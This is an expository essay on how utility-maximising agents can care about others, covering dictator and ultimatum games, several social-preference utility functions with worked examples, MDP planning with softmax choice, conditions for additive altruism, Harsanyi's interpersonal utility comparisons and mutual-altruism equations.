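# Other-regarding preferences in utility-maximising agents and in models of planning and helping

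## What does it mean for a utility-maximiser to care about someone else?

An agent has other-regarding preferences when its choices depend on how others fare as well as on what it gets for itself. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a household or a computer program. A mother who skips a meal so that her child can eat has these preferences, as does a gardener who would pay to see a neighbour's roses die. In *Social preferences*, Collins uses the term interchangeably with "social preferences" and applies it more broadly, including to concern for one's reputation and the habit of returning kindness. The simplest case is concern for how well someone else does.

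Economists, many philosophers and most people who work on automated planning use a model of choice in which an agent maximises utility. Whether such an agent is selfish depends on what the number called "utility" measures, though newcomers tend to take the phrase to imply selfishness.

### A ranking written in numbers

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so that outcome A gets a higher number than outcome B exactly when the agent prefers A to B. If someone likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than water, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 300, 2 and −7, since only the order matters. For a finite list of outcomes, such a function exists if the agent can compare any two of them (completeness) and its preferences never run in a circle (transitivity). Maximising utility then means choosing the outcome that is highest in one's own ranking.

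Risk asks for a little more. *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* has the standard textbook case, a 2006 article's coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The expected utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their chances:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}U(\$100) + \tfrac{1}{2}U(\$0)$$

If we set U($0) at 0 and U($100) at 1, a cautious person might have U($40) = 0.6. This person prefers a sure $40 to a fair coin toss for $100 or nothing, because the toss has an expected utility of 0.5, even though it pays $50 on average. The choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order, so only the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

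The 0.6 comes from the person's preferences, since they would be indifferent between $40 for certain and a 60% chance of $100. The sum therefore describes what the person prefers, and doesn't imply that they calculate utilities in order to arrive at a preference for the $40. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, proved that any agent whose preferences over gambles meet four consistency conditions chooses as if it were averaging utilities in this way. These conditions don't restrict what the agent cares about.

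### Own payoff and total utility

Experimenters study generosity with the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and gives as much or as little of it as they like to a second player, and the game ends. Suppose the sum is $10. Ben ranks the possible splits by what he keeps, so he keeps everything. Ana ranks keeping $7 and giving the stranger $3 first, an even split second and keeping everything last. Carl would give up one of his own dollars if that made the stranger lose five. All three can have complete rankings without cycles, so each can have a utility function and maximise it by acting on those preferences.

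Ben differs from Ana and Carl in how his own payoff relates to his total utility. An agent's own payoff is what it gets for itself, leaving out any concern for others. Ben's is $10 and Ana's is $7. An agent's total utility is what it maximises, and it includes both its own payoff and any concern it has for others. For Ben, the two always rise and fall together. Ana and Carl each give up some of their own payoff to reach a higher total utility, though Carl's concern for the stranger is ill will.

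The economist Geoffrey Hodgson, in *Altruism and morality* (2025), draws the same distinction between maximising payoffs and maximising utility. A payoff is an explicit reward, such as money, whose worth the players and the analyst both know, whereas nobody can observe utility. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments such as the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of some money and both get nothing if the responder rejects it. A responder who maximises payoff accepts any positive offer. Real responders often refuse low ones, and Collins cites a study of fifteen small-scale societies in which the average offer was well above zero in every one. Most dictators in the dictator game also give something. These results are strong evidence against the idea that everybody maximises their own payoff, but they are not evidence against the idea that people maximise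 utility, because a responder who prefers getting nothing to accepting an insulting offer maximises utility by refusing.

### Is the altruist only pleasing itself?

If Ana gives away $3 because doing so raises her total utility, one might suspect that she gave in order to get more of something for herself, and that her generosity is therefore a form of selfishness. Thomas Hobbes held a version of this view in 1651, writing that "no man giveth but with intention of good to himself". Philosophers call it psychological egoism, the thesis that self-interest underlies every human motive.

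Hodgson makes a modern version of the charge against economists. Altruism, as people have generally used the word, can leave the altruist worse off, but a utility-maximiser never willingly accepts a loss of utility. So when economists account for kindness by adding a "warm glow", a pleasant feeling that the giver gets from giving, they change the meaning of altruism, and their Good Samaritan is still an egoist. Hodgson concludes that economists must give up either the established meaning of altruism or the assumption of utility maximisation.

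The trouble with this argument, I think most decision theorists would reply, is that "utility" changes its meaning halfway through.

In the premise that nobody willingly accepts a loss of utility, "utility" means a place in a ranking, so the premise means only that agents choose what they rank highest. In the conclusion, the word means a benefit that Ana receives. The definitions of altruism that Hodgson quotes do not require a loss of utility in the technical sense. The philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition, for instance, refers to inconvenience to the agent, or at least no benefit, and Ana meets it because she is $3 poorer. To lose utility as well, she would have to pick a split that she ranks below another one available to her, which seems more like a mistake than a purer kind of giving.

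An egoist can define self-interest as doing what one most wants. An older entry on egoism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this move but notes that it makes every intentional action self-interested, and so makes egoism trivially true. Egoists meant to make an empirical claim about people, but this claim would be true no matter what people were like.

A better version of the suspicion is about feelings rather than utility. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, Pam saves Jim from a burning building, but perhaps she really wanted the good feeling of being a hero. Answering this requires separating what an agent wants from the satisfaction it may feel on getting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* distinguishes instrumental desires, which an agent has because it thinks fulfilling them will lead to something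 else it wants, from ultimate desires, which it has for their own sake. For example, someone who wants an espresso and believes the best one is on Main Street forms an instrumental desire to go there. Pam is an altruist in the philosophers' usual sense if her desire that Jim live is ultimate, and an egoist if she wants him alive only as a means to feeling good.

Suppose Pam could either save Jim but believe for the rest of her life that he had died, or leave him in the fire and take a pill that made her certain she had saved him. She will take the pill if she wants the glow, and save him if she wants him to live. A utility function can represent either preference, with utility depending on Pam's feelings in the first case and on Jim's survival in the second. Pam would ordinarily feel glad after saving Jim, but that doesn't show she did it for the feeling. It may even be evidence against egoism,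 since people are seldom glad about things they did not care about. The older Stanford entry makes a similar point about guilt. A soldier who acts to escape years of guilt may be prone to that guilt only because he already wanted, and not for his own sake, to do what he thought was right.

Some desires are hard to classify as egoistic or altruistic. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* mentions the desire that I *myself* be the one to relieve my friend's suffering, and the desire for revenge, which aims neither at one's own good nor at the other's. One can also ask whether a desire's origin affects its classification. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz count a desire for another's good as altruistic even if the agent acquired it by being rewarded, though they call such altruism "non-classical".

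Hodgson is right that a utility function fitted to behaviour does not reveal a motive, and that no observation can refute the bare claim that people maximise *some* utility. Ana's $3 could come from concern for the stranger or from a wish to think well of herself. If a person takes an option worth $4 over one worth $5, an economist can always suppose that the $4 option had some hidden attraction. But observation can refute a particular utility function, one that depends on named quantities in a fixed way, if people choose an option it ranks lower. Hodgson also doubts that people have stable rankings. On this view, a parent who dives into a river after a drowning child acts from a mixture of emotions and instincts, and the reasons come later. That may well be right about the parent, but it is an objection to treating people as maximisers and does not support the idea that maximisers must be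 selfish.

### From sympathy to planning

In a note to *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth supposed that two parties to a contract each count the other's utility, discounted by a "coefficient of effective sympathy". An appendix places most people between egoism and utilitarianism, as people for whom a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction". Little came of this for a long time. *A Theory of Social Interactions* (Becker, 1974) remarked that a few economists around 1900 had put other people's attributes into utility functions "but did nothing with them", and worked out what such functions imply for families, charity and envy. *From Philanthropy to "Altruism"* (Fontaine) traces the revival to a study of American philanthropy that began in 1959, for which Becker wrote some unpublished notes in 1961, though histories often start with his 1974 paper. Fontaine also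 describes a split between economists who fitted concern for others into the self-interest model and those who wanted an ethical model beside it (Amartya Sen's "sympathy" and "commitment"). From the 1980s, behavioural economists brought in the dictator and ultimatum games. In 2009, *Help or Hinder*, by the cognitive scientists Ullman, Baker and colleagues, built helping into a model of planning to explain how people recognise it when they see it.

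Planning needs more than a ranking of outcomes, because an agent usually reaches an outcome through many steps, some of which go wrong. The standard tool is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states, each a complete description of how things stand;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action (the earlier past makes no further difference, which is what "Markov" refers to);
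- a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each state;
- a discount factor, usually written γ, by which a reward shrinks for every step that the agent must wait for it.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value function gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state onwards if it follows the policy. This expected total plays the same role as expected utility did in the coin toss.

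Take a walker one square away from a flower. Ullman and colleagues charge their agents 1 for a move and 0.1 for staying put, and let the smaller agents' actions fail about 40% of the time; the walker can have the same costs and the same clumsiness. Being on the flower's square earns 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. Once there, the walker does best to stay, collecting 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 at every step, and the discounted sum of that endless stream is 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. Now let V be the value of the square next to the flower when the walker always tries to move. A try costs 1, succeeds with chance 0.6 and otherwise leaves the walker where it was:

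$$V = -1 + 0.9\,(0.6 \times 9 + 0.4 \times V)$$

Solving this gives V ≈ 6.03. Waiting one step before setting off is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 6.03 ≈ 5.33, so moving now is better by about 0.70.

A perfect maximiser would move every time. People and animals are less tidy. In learning tasks, as *The Observation Equation* explains, they pick the option with the better chance of reward more often, but not always. Modellers capture this with the softmax rule, under which the probability of an action grows with the exponential of its value:

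$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{state}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{value of the action in that state})$$

The number β sets how strictly the agent follows the values. With β = 2, the value Ullman and colleagues use, the odds that the walker moves are exp(2 × 0.70), or about 4 to 1, so it moves roughly 80% of the time. At β = 0 it moves half the time, and at β = 10 it fails to move less than once in a thousand steps. Doubling every reward and cost has the same effect on the walker's choices as doubling β. Someone who sees it hesitate therefore cannot tell from its choices alone whether it cares little about the flower or chooses erratically.

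The walker's rewards depend only on a flower and the effort of walking, but the definition of an MDP doesn't require this. A second agent could receive more reward as the walker gets nearer to the flower. It would calculate its plan in the same way, though it would first need some idea of the walker's goal.

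## How is another's welfare written into a utility function?

An agent must choose among three options, each a pair of payoffs written (self, other): A is (8, 2), B is (6, 6) and C is (5, 10). A selfish agent picks A. The choice of an agent that also cares about the other depends on how its utility function combines the two numbers. Economists have proposed several functions, which lead to different choices even in this small case. For now, the payoffs are in dollars, and the example assumes that dollars measure how well each party does, which is often false.

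### A single weight

The simplest function adds the other's payoff to the agent's own after multiplying it by a welfare weight, w:

$$U = \text{own payoff} + w \times \text{other's payoff}$$

With w = 0.4, option A is worth 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 8.8, B is worth 8.4 and C is worth 9, so the agent picks C. At this weight, the agent will pay up to 40 cents to bring the other a dollar. At w = 0 the agent is indifferent to the other, and a negative weight makes the other's losses attractive. Edgeworth's "coefficient of effective sympathy" was a weight of this kind.

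Some authors scale the formula differently. Jern and Kemp (2014), in *Reasoning about social choices and social relationships*, make the weights on self and other add up to one and use a separate plus or minus sign for goodwill or ill will. A weight of 0.3 on the other then means a weight of 0.7 on oneself, so the agent would pay up to 0.3/0.7 of a dollar, about 43 cents, to bring the other a dollar, and it picks C. In the first formula, a weight of 0.3 leads to A. Anyone comparing weights from two papers has to check which convention each uses.

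A single weight rules out much ordinary behaviour. In the dictator game, where each dollar given costs a dollar, an agent with a weight below 1 gives nothing and an agent with a weight above 1 gives everything. Ana, who most prefers to keep $7 of the $10, cannot have such a function. Someone who picks B from the three options cannot have one either. B beats A only if w is above 0.5 and beats C only if w is below 0.25, so no weight makes B the best option, and the agent switches from A to C as w passes 0.375. Yet many people would pick B, presumably because its payoffs are equal.

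### Disliking inequality

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, put the attraction of equality into the function directly. For two players with payoffs $x_i$ (self) and $x_j$ (other), it is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

The agent starts from its own payoff and subtracts α times the gap if it is behind, or β times the gap if it is ahead. Let α be 0.5 and β be 0.4. In A the agent is ahead by 6, so its utility is 8 − 0.4 × 6 = 5.6. In B there is no gap, so its utility is 6. In C it is behind by 5, so its utility is 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The agent picks B because B gives it the highest utility.

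Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people in earlier studies minded being behind more than being ahead. They also keep β between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. At β = 1, they would burn a dollar just to be less far ahead, which seems implausible. Fehr and Schmidt set no upper limit on α. Someone who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so reduces the other's payoff by at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $3 when α is 0.5 and $1.25 when α is 4.

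The function accounts for rejections in the ultimatum game. A responder who is offered a share s of the money gets s − α(1 − 2s) by accepting, since the proposer keeps 1 − s, and gets zero by refusing. Accepting is better only if

$$s > \frac{\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}$$

With α = 0.5 the threshold is a quarter, so this responder rejects any offer below $2.50 out of $10. The threshold never exceeds one half, however large α gets.

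The same person can look entirely selfish in a market. Suppose two responders compete for an offer of 50 cents out of $10, and a coin toss decides who gets it if both accept. With more than two players, Fehr and Schmidt divide each penalty by the number of other players, here two. A responder who refuses while the rival accepts gets nothing and falls behind both other players, for a utility of −2.5. Accepting is better because it gives an even chance of −2.5 or −1.85. Refusing no longer prevents the unequal outcome, so the responder has no reason to give up a chance at the 50 cents. Much of the model's appeal was that one set of preferences could produce both the fair-looking behaviour experimenters had found in bargaining and the selfish-looking behaviour they had found in markets.

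A second model of the same period, from Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, has the agent compare its payoff with the group's total instead of with each other person's payoff. Utility is a function of the agent's own payoff and its share of the total:

$$U_i = f(x_i, \sigma_i), \qquad \sigma_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}$$

For a given payoff, the agent's utility is highest when its share of the total is 1/n, where n is the number of players. The model doesn't specify the form of f. A simple choice for two players is to subtract 25 times the squared difference between the agent's share and one half from its payoff. This gives utilities of 5.75 for A, 6 for B and about 4.3 for C, so the agent picks B again.

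The two models can give different results in larger groups. If an agent has $6 while the other two have $10 and $2, its share is a third, so the share model does not reduce its utility for inequality. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the agent loses utility both for being behind one person and for being ahead of another, and with the parameters above its utility falls from 6 to 4.2. Fehr and Schmidt use this difference to argue against the share model. When one member of a group free-rides, the others often pay to punish that member specifically, but an agent that cares only about its own share would be equally content to punish a fellow cooperator. Neither model includes a concern for inequality between two other people.

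Smooth and linear penalties also lead to different choices. In the $10 dictator game, an agent with Fehr and Schmidt's linear function keeps everything if β is below 0.5 and splits evenly if β is above it, so it never keeps $7. With the squared penalty, the agent always keeps somewhat more than half, because the penalty for a small departure from equality is almost zero. If the penalty is 25 times the squared distance from an equal share, it keeps exactly $7. Fehr and Schmidt count the absence of even splits against the share model, since some people do choose them, but concede that their own linear function does not fit everyone in dictator games.

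### Helping whoever has less

A person who turns down a mean offer narrows the gap between the two players and also punishes the one who made the offer. For this reason Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, doubted that the early experiments had shown a dislike of inequality at all. They proposed that people want to raise everyone's payoff and are especially keen to help whoever has least. In its general form the function is

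$$U_i = (1-\lambda)\,x_i + \lambda\left[\delta \min(x_1,\dots,x_n) + (1-\delta)\sum_j x_j\right]$$

Here λ is the weight the agent gives to the group rather than to itself, and δ is the share of that weight given to the worst-off member rather than to the total. With λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, the three options are worth 7.4, 7.8 and 8.0, so the agent picks C. If δ rises to 0.6, they are worth 6.6, 7.2 and 7.0, so the agent picks B. The poorer party gets 6 under B and 5 under C, but the total is 3 lower under B.

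For two people, Charness and Rabin use a simpler formula that covers most of these theories. The agent puts one weight on the other's payoff when ahead and another when behind, and the remainder on its own payoff. Different ranges of the two weights then correspond to different characters:

- An agent whose weights are both negative is competitive and wants to do well compared with the other.
- An agent with a positive weight when ahead and a negative one when behind is averse to inequality. Fehr and Schmidt's β is the weight when ahead, and their α with a minus sign is the weight when behind.
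- An agent whose weights are both positive, with the larger one applying when it is ahead, has what Charness and Rabin call social-welfare preferences.

The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether an agent gives negative or positive weight to the payoff of someone richer than itself. An inequality-averse agent would pay to reduce that person's payoff, while Charness and Rabin's agent would pay a little to increase it. Their formula also has a third parameter, which sets how much the weight drops when the other person has behaved badly, regardless of who is richer.

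### A curved trade-off

In all these functions except the share model, the exchange rate between the two payoffs is constant or jumps once, at equality. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, let it vary smoothly, using a formula that economists had long applied to ordinary goods such as food and clothing:

$$U = \left(a\,x_s^{\rho} + (1-a)\,x_o^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The payoffs to self and other are $x_s$ and $x_o$, and $a$ is the degree of selfishness. The exponent $\rho$, which cannot exceed 1, sets how readily the agent will trade one payoff for the other. At $\rho = 1$ the formula is a weighted sum. As $\rho$ approaches zero, it becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, $x_s^{a} x_o^{1-a}$. As $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity, only the smaller of the two payoffs matters.

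The effect of ρ is easiest to see when the relative value of keeping and giving changes. Andreoni and Miller asked students to divide tokens that were worth different amounts to the two parties. Suppose there are 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 2 points if passed on. An agent that maximises the total passes all 60. An agent that maximises the smaller payoff passes 20, which leaves both parties with 40 points. A Cobb–Douglas agent with a = 0.7 passes 30% of the tokens, or 18. If the values are reversed, so that a token is worth 2 points kept and 1 point passed, the first agent passes none, the second doubles its giving to 40 tokens, and the Cobb–Douglas agent still passes 18.

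Andreoni and Miller also tested whether any sensible utility function could describe such choices. A person fails the test if their choices form a cycle, for instance if they pick P when Q was available and later pick Q from a budget that would have bought P with something left over. Of 176 students, 18 failed at least once, and only three did so seriously. For nearly everyone else, some smooth trade-off between self and other would have produced the choices they made.

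Here are the utilities of the three options under each function. The numbers compare only within a row.

| Function | A (8, 2) | B (6, 6) | C (5, 10) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 8 | 6 | 5 | A |
| Single weight, w = 0.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 | 9 | C |
| Inequality aversion, α = 0.5, β = 0.4 | 5.6 | 6 | 2.5 | B |
| Share of the total, squared penalty × 25 | 5.75 | 6 | 4.3 | B |
| Worst-off and total, λ = 0.5, δ = 0.4 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 8.0 | C |
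| Cobb–Douglas, a = 0.7 | 5.3 | 6 | 6.2 | C |

The share function and the Cobb–Douglas function in the table both reproduce Ana's ranking of the $10 splits, but she would choose B under one and C under the other. Her choices in the dictator game don't show which function she has, because the total in that game never changes and she rarely has less than the other player. To tell the functions apart, an experimenter has to vary the price of giving and test her both when she has less than the other player and when she has more.

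### When the giving itself counts

So far utility has depended only on who ends up with what. A donor to charity may also value being the one who gives. EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* sets out the three functions that the economist James Andreoni compared. Let x be what the donor keeps, g the donor's own gift and G the total that the charity receives from everyone:

$$U(x, G) \qquad U(x, g) \qquad U(x, G, g)$$

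The function on the left describes a pure altruist, for whom only the charity's total counts. The middle function describes a donor who gets only a warm glow from giving. The function on the right describes an impure altruist, for whom the gift counts twice, once as part of the total and once as the donor's own.

Pure altruists and warm-glow donors respond differently when others give. Suppose a donor has $100 and a shelter has already received $20 from others. A pure altruist with utility ln x + ln G, where x is what the donor keeps and G is the shelter's total, gives $40, leaving $60 on each side. If the government taxes the donor $10 and passes it to the shelter, the donor cuts the gift to $30 and the shelter still has $60. Economists call this complete crowding out. A pure warm-glow donor with utility ln x + ln g, where g is the donor's own gift, gives $50 before the tax and $45 after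 it, so the shelter gains $5. An impure altruist with utility ln x + ½ ln G + ½ ln g reduces the gift from about $45.90 to $39.60, so the shelter gains about $3.70.

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, argued that impure altruism fits the facts better than pure altruism because crowding out is incomplete in practice. Impure altruism also implies that moving money from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones raises total giving. Under pure altruism, small transfers between donors have no effect, because each donor adjusts their giving to restore the old total.

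Warm glow doesn't fit into the table above, because a payoff pair like (5, 10) doesn't show who brought it about. If a stranger moves the payoffs from A to C, a pure altruist is as pleased as if it had done so itself, while a warm-glow giver has missed the chance to give. Evren and Minardi (2011) trace the glow to the options the giver passed up. On their account, a person who feels it wants selfish options to be available even while planning not to take them. Someone who would rather donate $3 freely than have it deducted from their pay has this preference, and an observer can detect it by offering a choice between the two arrangements. Chan, Knowles and colleagues use people's giving decisions and a Cobb–Douglas function for impure altruism to place each donor on a scale from pure warm glow to pure altruism.

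### What stands for the other's welfare?

Dollars are convenient in a laboratory, where the players are strangers who know each other's earnings and little else. Outside it, a helper has at least four candidates for the quantity to be weighted:

- money or goods, whatever the recipient gets out of them;
- the recipient's own payoff, or how good the outcome is for them alone;
- the satisfaction of the recipient's preferences, including preferences about other people;
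- the helper's own view of what is good for the recipient.

A helper's concern is nonpaternalistic under either of the middle two, meaning that it follows the recipient's own ranking, and paternalistic under the last. Weighting goods directly is also paternalistic if the helper does so regardless of what the recipient prefers, though often the helper is only using money as a proxy for preferences it doesn't know.

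*Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) gives an example in which two people go out to dinner and x is how spicy the food is, from 0 to 1. The first person's enjoyment is √x and the second's is 1 − x, so the first likes spicy food and the second doesn't. The first person chooses the restaurant, putting a weight of one third on their own enjoyment and two thirds on their companion's. If they go by the companion's taste, they maximise ⅓√x + ⅔(1 − x) and pick a spiciness of about 0.06. If they believe that spicy food is good for everybody and value the companion's dinner at √x as well, they pick 1. The weights are the same in both cases, so someone who looked only at the weights would judge the two choosers equally caring.

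A helper's choice of gift is a rough test of whether they are paternalistic. A nonpaternalistic helper with $20 to spend will usually give cash, because the recipient can then buy what they most prefer. A paternalistic helper may prefer to give a $20 grocery voucher. But overriding a recipient's choice isn't always paternalistic. If the recipient is about to eat spoiled soup, believing it is safe, a helper who takes it away is correcting that false belief and serving the recipient's own preference for staying well.

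The formula always uses the helper's estimate of how the recipient fares, as Jern and Kemp point out about their own model, in which one person picks a sweet for two people. That estimate can be wrong. A generous chooser who is mistaken about the other person's favourite will pick the wrong sweet, which can look to an observer like indifference or malice.

A further problem arises when the helper's utility function includes the recipient's preferences about other people and the recipient also cares about the helper, because each one's utility then depends on the other's.

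### When does an additive function exist?

The formulas above assume that concern for another person can be added to one's own utility. Simon and colleagues ask what conditions two people's preferences must meet for this to hold, and for both people to measure each person's welfare in the same way. Let $x_1$ be what happens to Person 1 and $x_2$ what happens to Person 2. The utility functions here rank sure outcomes, not gambles.

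On one definition, a person's preferences are altruistic if the person always prefers an outcome that is better for one party and no worse for the other. This excludes envy, and so it excludes the utility functions of Fehr and Schmidt and of Ockenfels and Bolton, in which an agent that is behind prefers the other to have less. Under fairly weak consistency conditions, altruistic preferences have a value function that combines a value for $x_1$ with a value for $x_2$ in some way.

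For the combination to be a sum, trade-offs must chain together, a requirement known as the Thomsen condition. Suppose Ana is indifferent between (8, 2) and (6, 6), and also between (6, 0) and (5, 2). Adding up both sides and cancelling what they share, she must be indifferent between (8, 0) and (5, 6). If this works for every such set of pairs, Person 1 has an additive function, with weights w and single-person value functions v:

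$$V_1 = w_{11}v_{11}(x_1) + w_{12}v_{12}(x_2)$$

Person 2 has a similar one. A single weight passes the test. Andreoni and Miller's curve also passes, because raising each payoff to the power ρ turns the curve into a sum. Charness and Rabin's function generally fails, because the weight on the other party's payoff depends on which of the two is behind.

A further condition, midvalue consistency, connects $v_{12}$, Person 1's idea of how good things are for Person 2, with $v_{22}$, Person 2's own idea. Suppose a spouse could have anywhere from zero to eight hours of free time this weekend, and regards the step from zero to two hours as exactly as big an improvement as the step from two to eight, meaning that each step would justify the same sacrifice elsewhere. Two hours is then the midvalue between zero and eight hours. The two people are midvalue consistent if, for any two outcomes that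 either of them might experience, they agree on the midvalue whenever both have one.

Theorem 1 takes two people who each meet the conditions for an additive function. It states that there are shared functions $v_1$ and $v_2$ such that

$$V_1 = w_{11}v_1(x_1) + w_{12}v_2(x_2), \qquad V_2 = w_{21}v_1(x_1) + w_{22}v_2(x_2)$$

if and only if midvalue consistency holds. The proof is short. Writing out the indifferences that define a midvalue and cancelling the common terms shows that its value lies exactly halfway between the values of the two ends. If both people agree on every halfway point, their value functions have the same shape and can differ only in zero point and unit.

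The theorem provides a way to check whether concern for another person is nonpaternalistic. The chilli enthusiast who values a companion's dinner at √x, when the companion values it at 1 − x, cannot meet its conditions. The conditions leave the four weights free, so the couple may still disagree about how much each of them matters. Agreement on halfway points is still a strong requirement, and friends who agree on which outcomes are better for each of them could easily fail to meet it.

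### Why a weight needs a scale

The shared functions in Theorem 1 are unique only up to their zero points and units, and the choice of unit changes the weights. If the other's payoffs in the earlier example with w = 0.4 are readings on a scale of wellbeing, doubling the size of the unit turns 2, 6 and 10 into 1, 3 and 5. The other person's wellbeing is the same, but the options are now worth 8.4, 7.2 and 7, so the agent picks A instead of C. It would need a weight of 0.8 to keep its old preferences. Simon and colleagues note that rescaling one value function requires adjusting the weights to match.

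Changing the zero point doesn't affect the choice of an agent that puts a single weight on the other's welfare, because it adds the same amount to every option. It can affect an inequality-averse agent's choice. If 5 is added to each of the other's readings, Fehr and Schmidt's agent moves from B to A, because B now puts it 5 behind. Both methods require comparing the sizes of two people's gains, but a penalty for being ahead or behind also requires knowing which of them is better off.

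One way to set the scales is to run each person's from the worst available outcome to the best. Simon and colleagues suggest a scale like this for eliciting weights, for example by asking a husband whether he would give up two hours of leisure to move his wife's overall value from its lowest possible level to its highest. This gives the question a definite meaning, but the weight then depends on which outcomes are available. Stretching the payoffs in A, B and C to run from 0 to 1 for each party changes the weight from 0.4 to 1.07. Adding a fourth option, (0, 0), which nobody would pick, makes it 0.5 instead. The rule also gives a person who mildly prefers one film to another the same range as someone who would be miserable all evening at the wrong one.

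This rescaling doesn't change how much of its own payoff the agent will give up to move the other from one particular outcome to another. That amount reflects the agent's preferences, and we can infer it from the agent's choices, but we can't infer how much weight the agent gives the other's welfare separately from how much it thinks the other would gain. For example, a man who won't cross the road to bring his neighbour a newspaper may care little about the neighbour, or he may think the neighbour hardly wants the paper.

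### Comparing utilities between people

Separating the two requires comparing one person's gain with another's. Simon and colleagues observe that every model of altruism relies on such a comparison, and that some economists consider it impossible. John Harsanyi made the best-known proposal for how to compare gains in 1955 and developed it over the next two decades.

Harsanyi started from the way people ordinarily compare others' welfare. If you have one spare concert ticket and two friends, you imagine being each friend, with that friend's tastes instead of your own, and ask who would enjoy the concert more. Harsanyi treated this as a preference between positions, where a position is being a certain person in certain circumstances. If such preferences extend to gambles and meet the usual consistency conditions, a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents them and puts everyone's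 positions on one scale.

Suppose Ana gives a utility of 0 to being Ana with nothing and 8 to being Ana with $8. She then imagines being Dan, who has debts and different tastes. If she is indifferent between being Dan with $2 and an even chance of being Ana with nothing or Ana with $8, then being Dan with $2 has a utility of 4. Suppose a similar judgement gives being Dan with $10 a utility of 6. These two judgements are enough to place all of Dan's utilities on Ana's scale, because his own choices among gambles already fix them apart from a zero point and a unit. Ana has to respect those choices when she ranks the positions in which she is Dan, so the method is nonpaternalistic.

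On its own this gives only Ana's comparison. Harsanyi argued that causes such as biology and upbringing make people's tastes differ, and that anyone exposed to the same causes would react the same way. With enough knowledge of those causes, everybody would arrive at the same comparisons.

The economist Lionel Robbins had expressed the main doubt about comparing people's welfare in the 1930s. He retold a story about a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's principle of counting everyone equally because he claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but could think of no observation that would prove him wrong. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical choice, not a finding. Harsanyi answered that we compare other minds with our own by assuming that similar people in similar conditions feel similar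 things, much as we assume that they have minds at all. This assumption is reasonable when comparing how a toothache feels to two siblings, but much less secure for people, or creatures, who differ a great deal.

The philosopher John Broome disputed the claim that everybody would agree. Ana and Carl could know exactly what made Dan love a quiet life and still disagree about whether it is better to be Dan on his porch or Ana on a mountain. Knowing what causes a preference does not require anyone to share it, and if Ana and Carl each have their own preferences between the two lives, there are again two scales.

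Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised another objection: utilities derived from gambles represent preferences, and further argument is needed to show that they also measure wellbeing. The cautious person who valued a sure $40 at 0.6 of $100 may get 0.6 times as much wellbeing from $40 as from $100, or may simply dislike risk. If Ana dislikes risk, the 4 she assigns to Dan partly reflects that dislike.

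These objections matter more for some uses of a weight than for others. Ana can act on her own comparison, as she does when she gives away the concert ticket, even if it is wrong or nobody else accepts it. But claims that Ana cares about Dan twice as much as Carl does, or that a helper gives everyone equal weight, depend on a common scale, and Harsanyi's method provides one only if people's imagined preferences agree.

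## What happens when two agents care about each other's total utility?

Ana and Dan are friends, and each wants the other to do well by the other's own standards, which include how well their friend is doing. So to know how well off Dan is, Ana has to know how well off she is herself, and that depends partly on how well off Dan is.

The weights so far have applied to the other party's own payoff. Here they apply to the other party's total utility. Suppose Ana's own payoff is 6 and Dan's is 3, on a scale that both accept, and each puts a weight of 0.5 on the other:

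$$U_A = 6 + 0.5\,U_D, \qquad U_D = 3 + 0.5\,U_A$$

Substituting Dan's equation into Ana's gives $U_A = 7.5 + 0.25\,U_A$, so Ana's total utility is 10 and Dan's is 3 + 5 = 8.

Two friends could reach the same numbers without solving simultaneous equations, by watching each other's moods. The economist Theodore Bergstrom described how in a paper in *Valuing Environmental Health Risk Reductions to Children* (2003), the proceedings of a workshop sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency. In his example, Archie and Bess, a couple, each see how happy the other is after a short delay. If Ana and Dan do the same, starting from utilities of 6 and 3, their utilities rise to 7.5 and 6, then to 9 and 6.75, then to about 9.4 and 7.5, and eventually settle at 10 and 8. Each trip round the loop, from Ana to Dan and back, shrinks the remaining gap to these final values to a quarter of its size,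 because the product of the two weights is a quarter.

For any own payoffs $x_A$ and $x_D$, with Ana's weight on Dan written a and Dan's weight on Ana written b, the solution is

$$U_A = \frac{x_A + a\,x_D}{1-ab}, \qquad U_D = \frac{x_D + b\,x_A}{1-ab}$$

Neither friend can change the denominator, so as long as it is positive, Ana ranks outcomes exactly as she would if she put the weight a on Dan's own payoff and ignored his feelings about her. With only two people, then, the loop rescales their utilities without changing their choices, and nobody could tell from Ana's choices over payoffs whether she cares about Dan's own payoff or his total utility.

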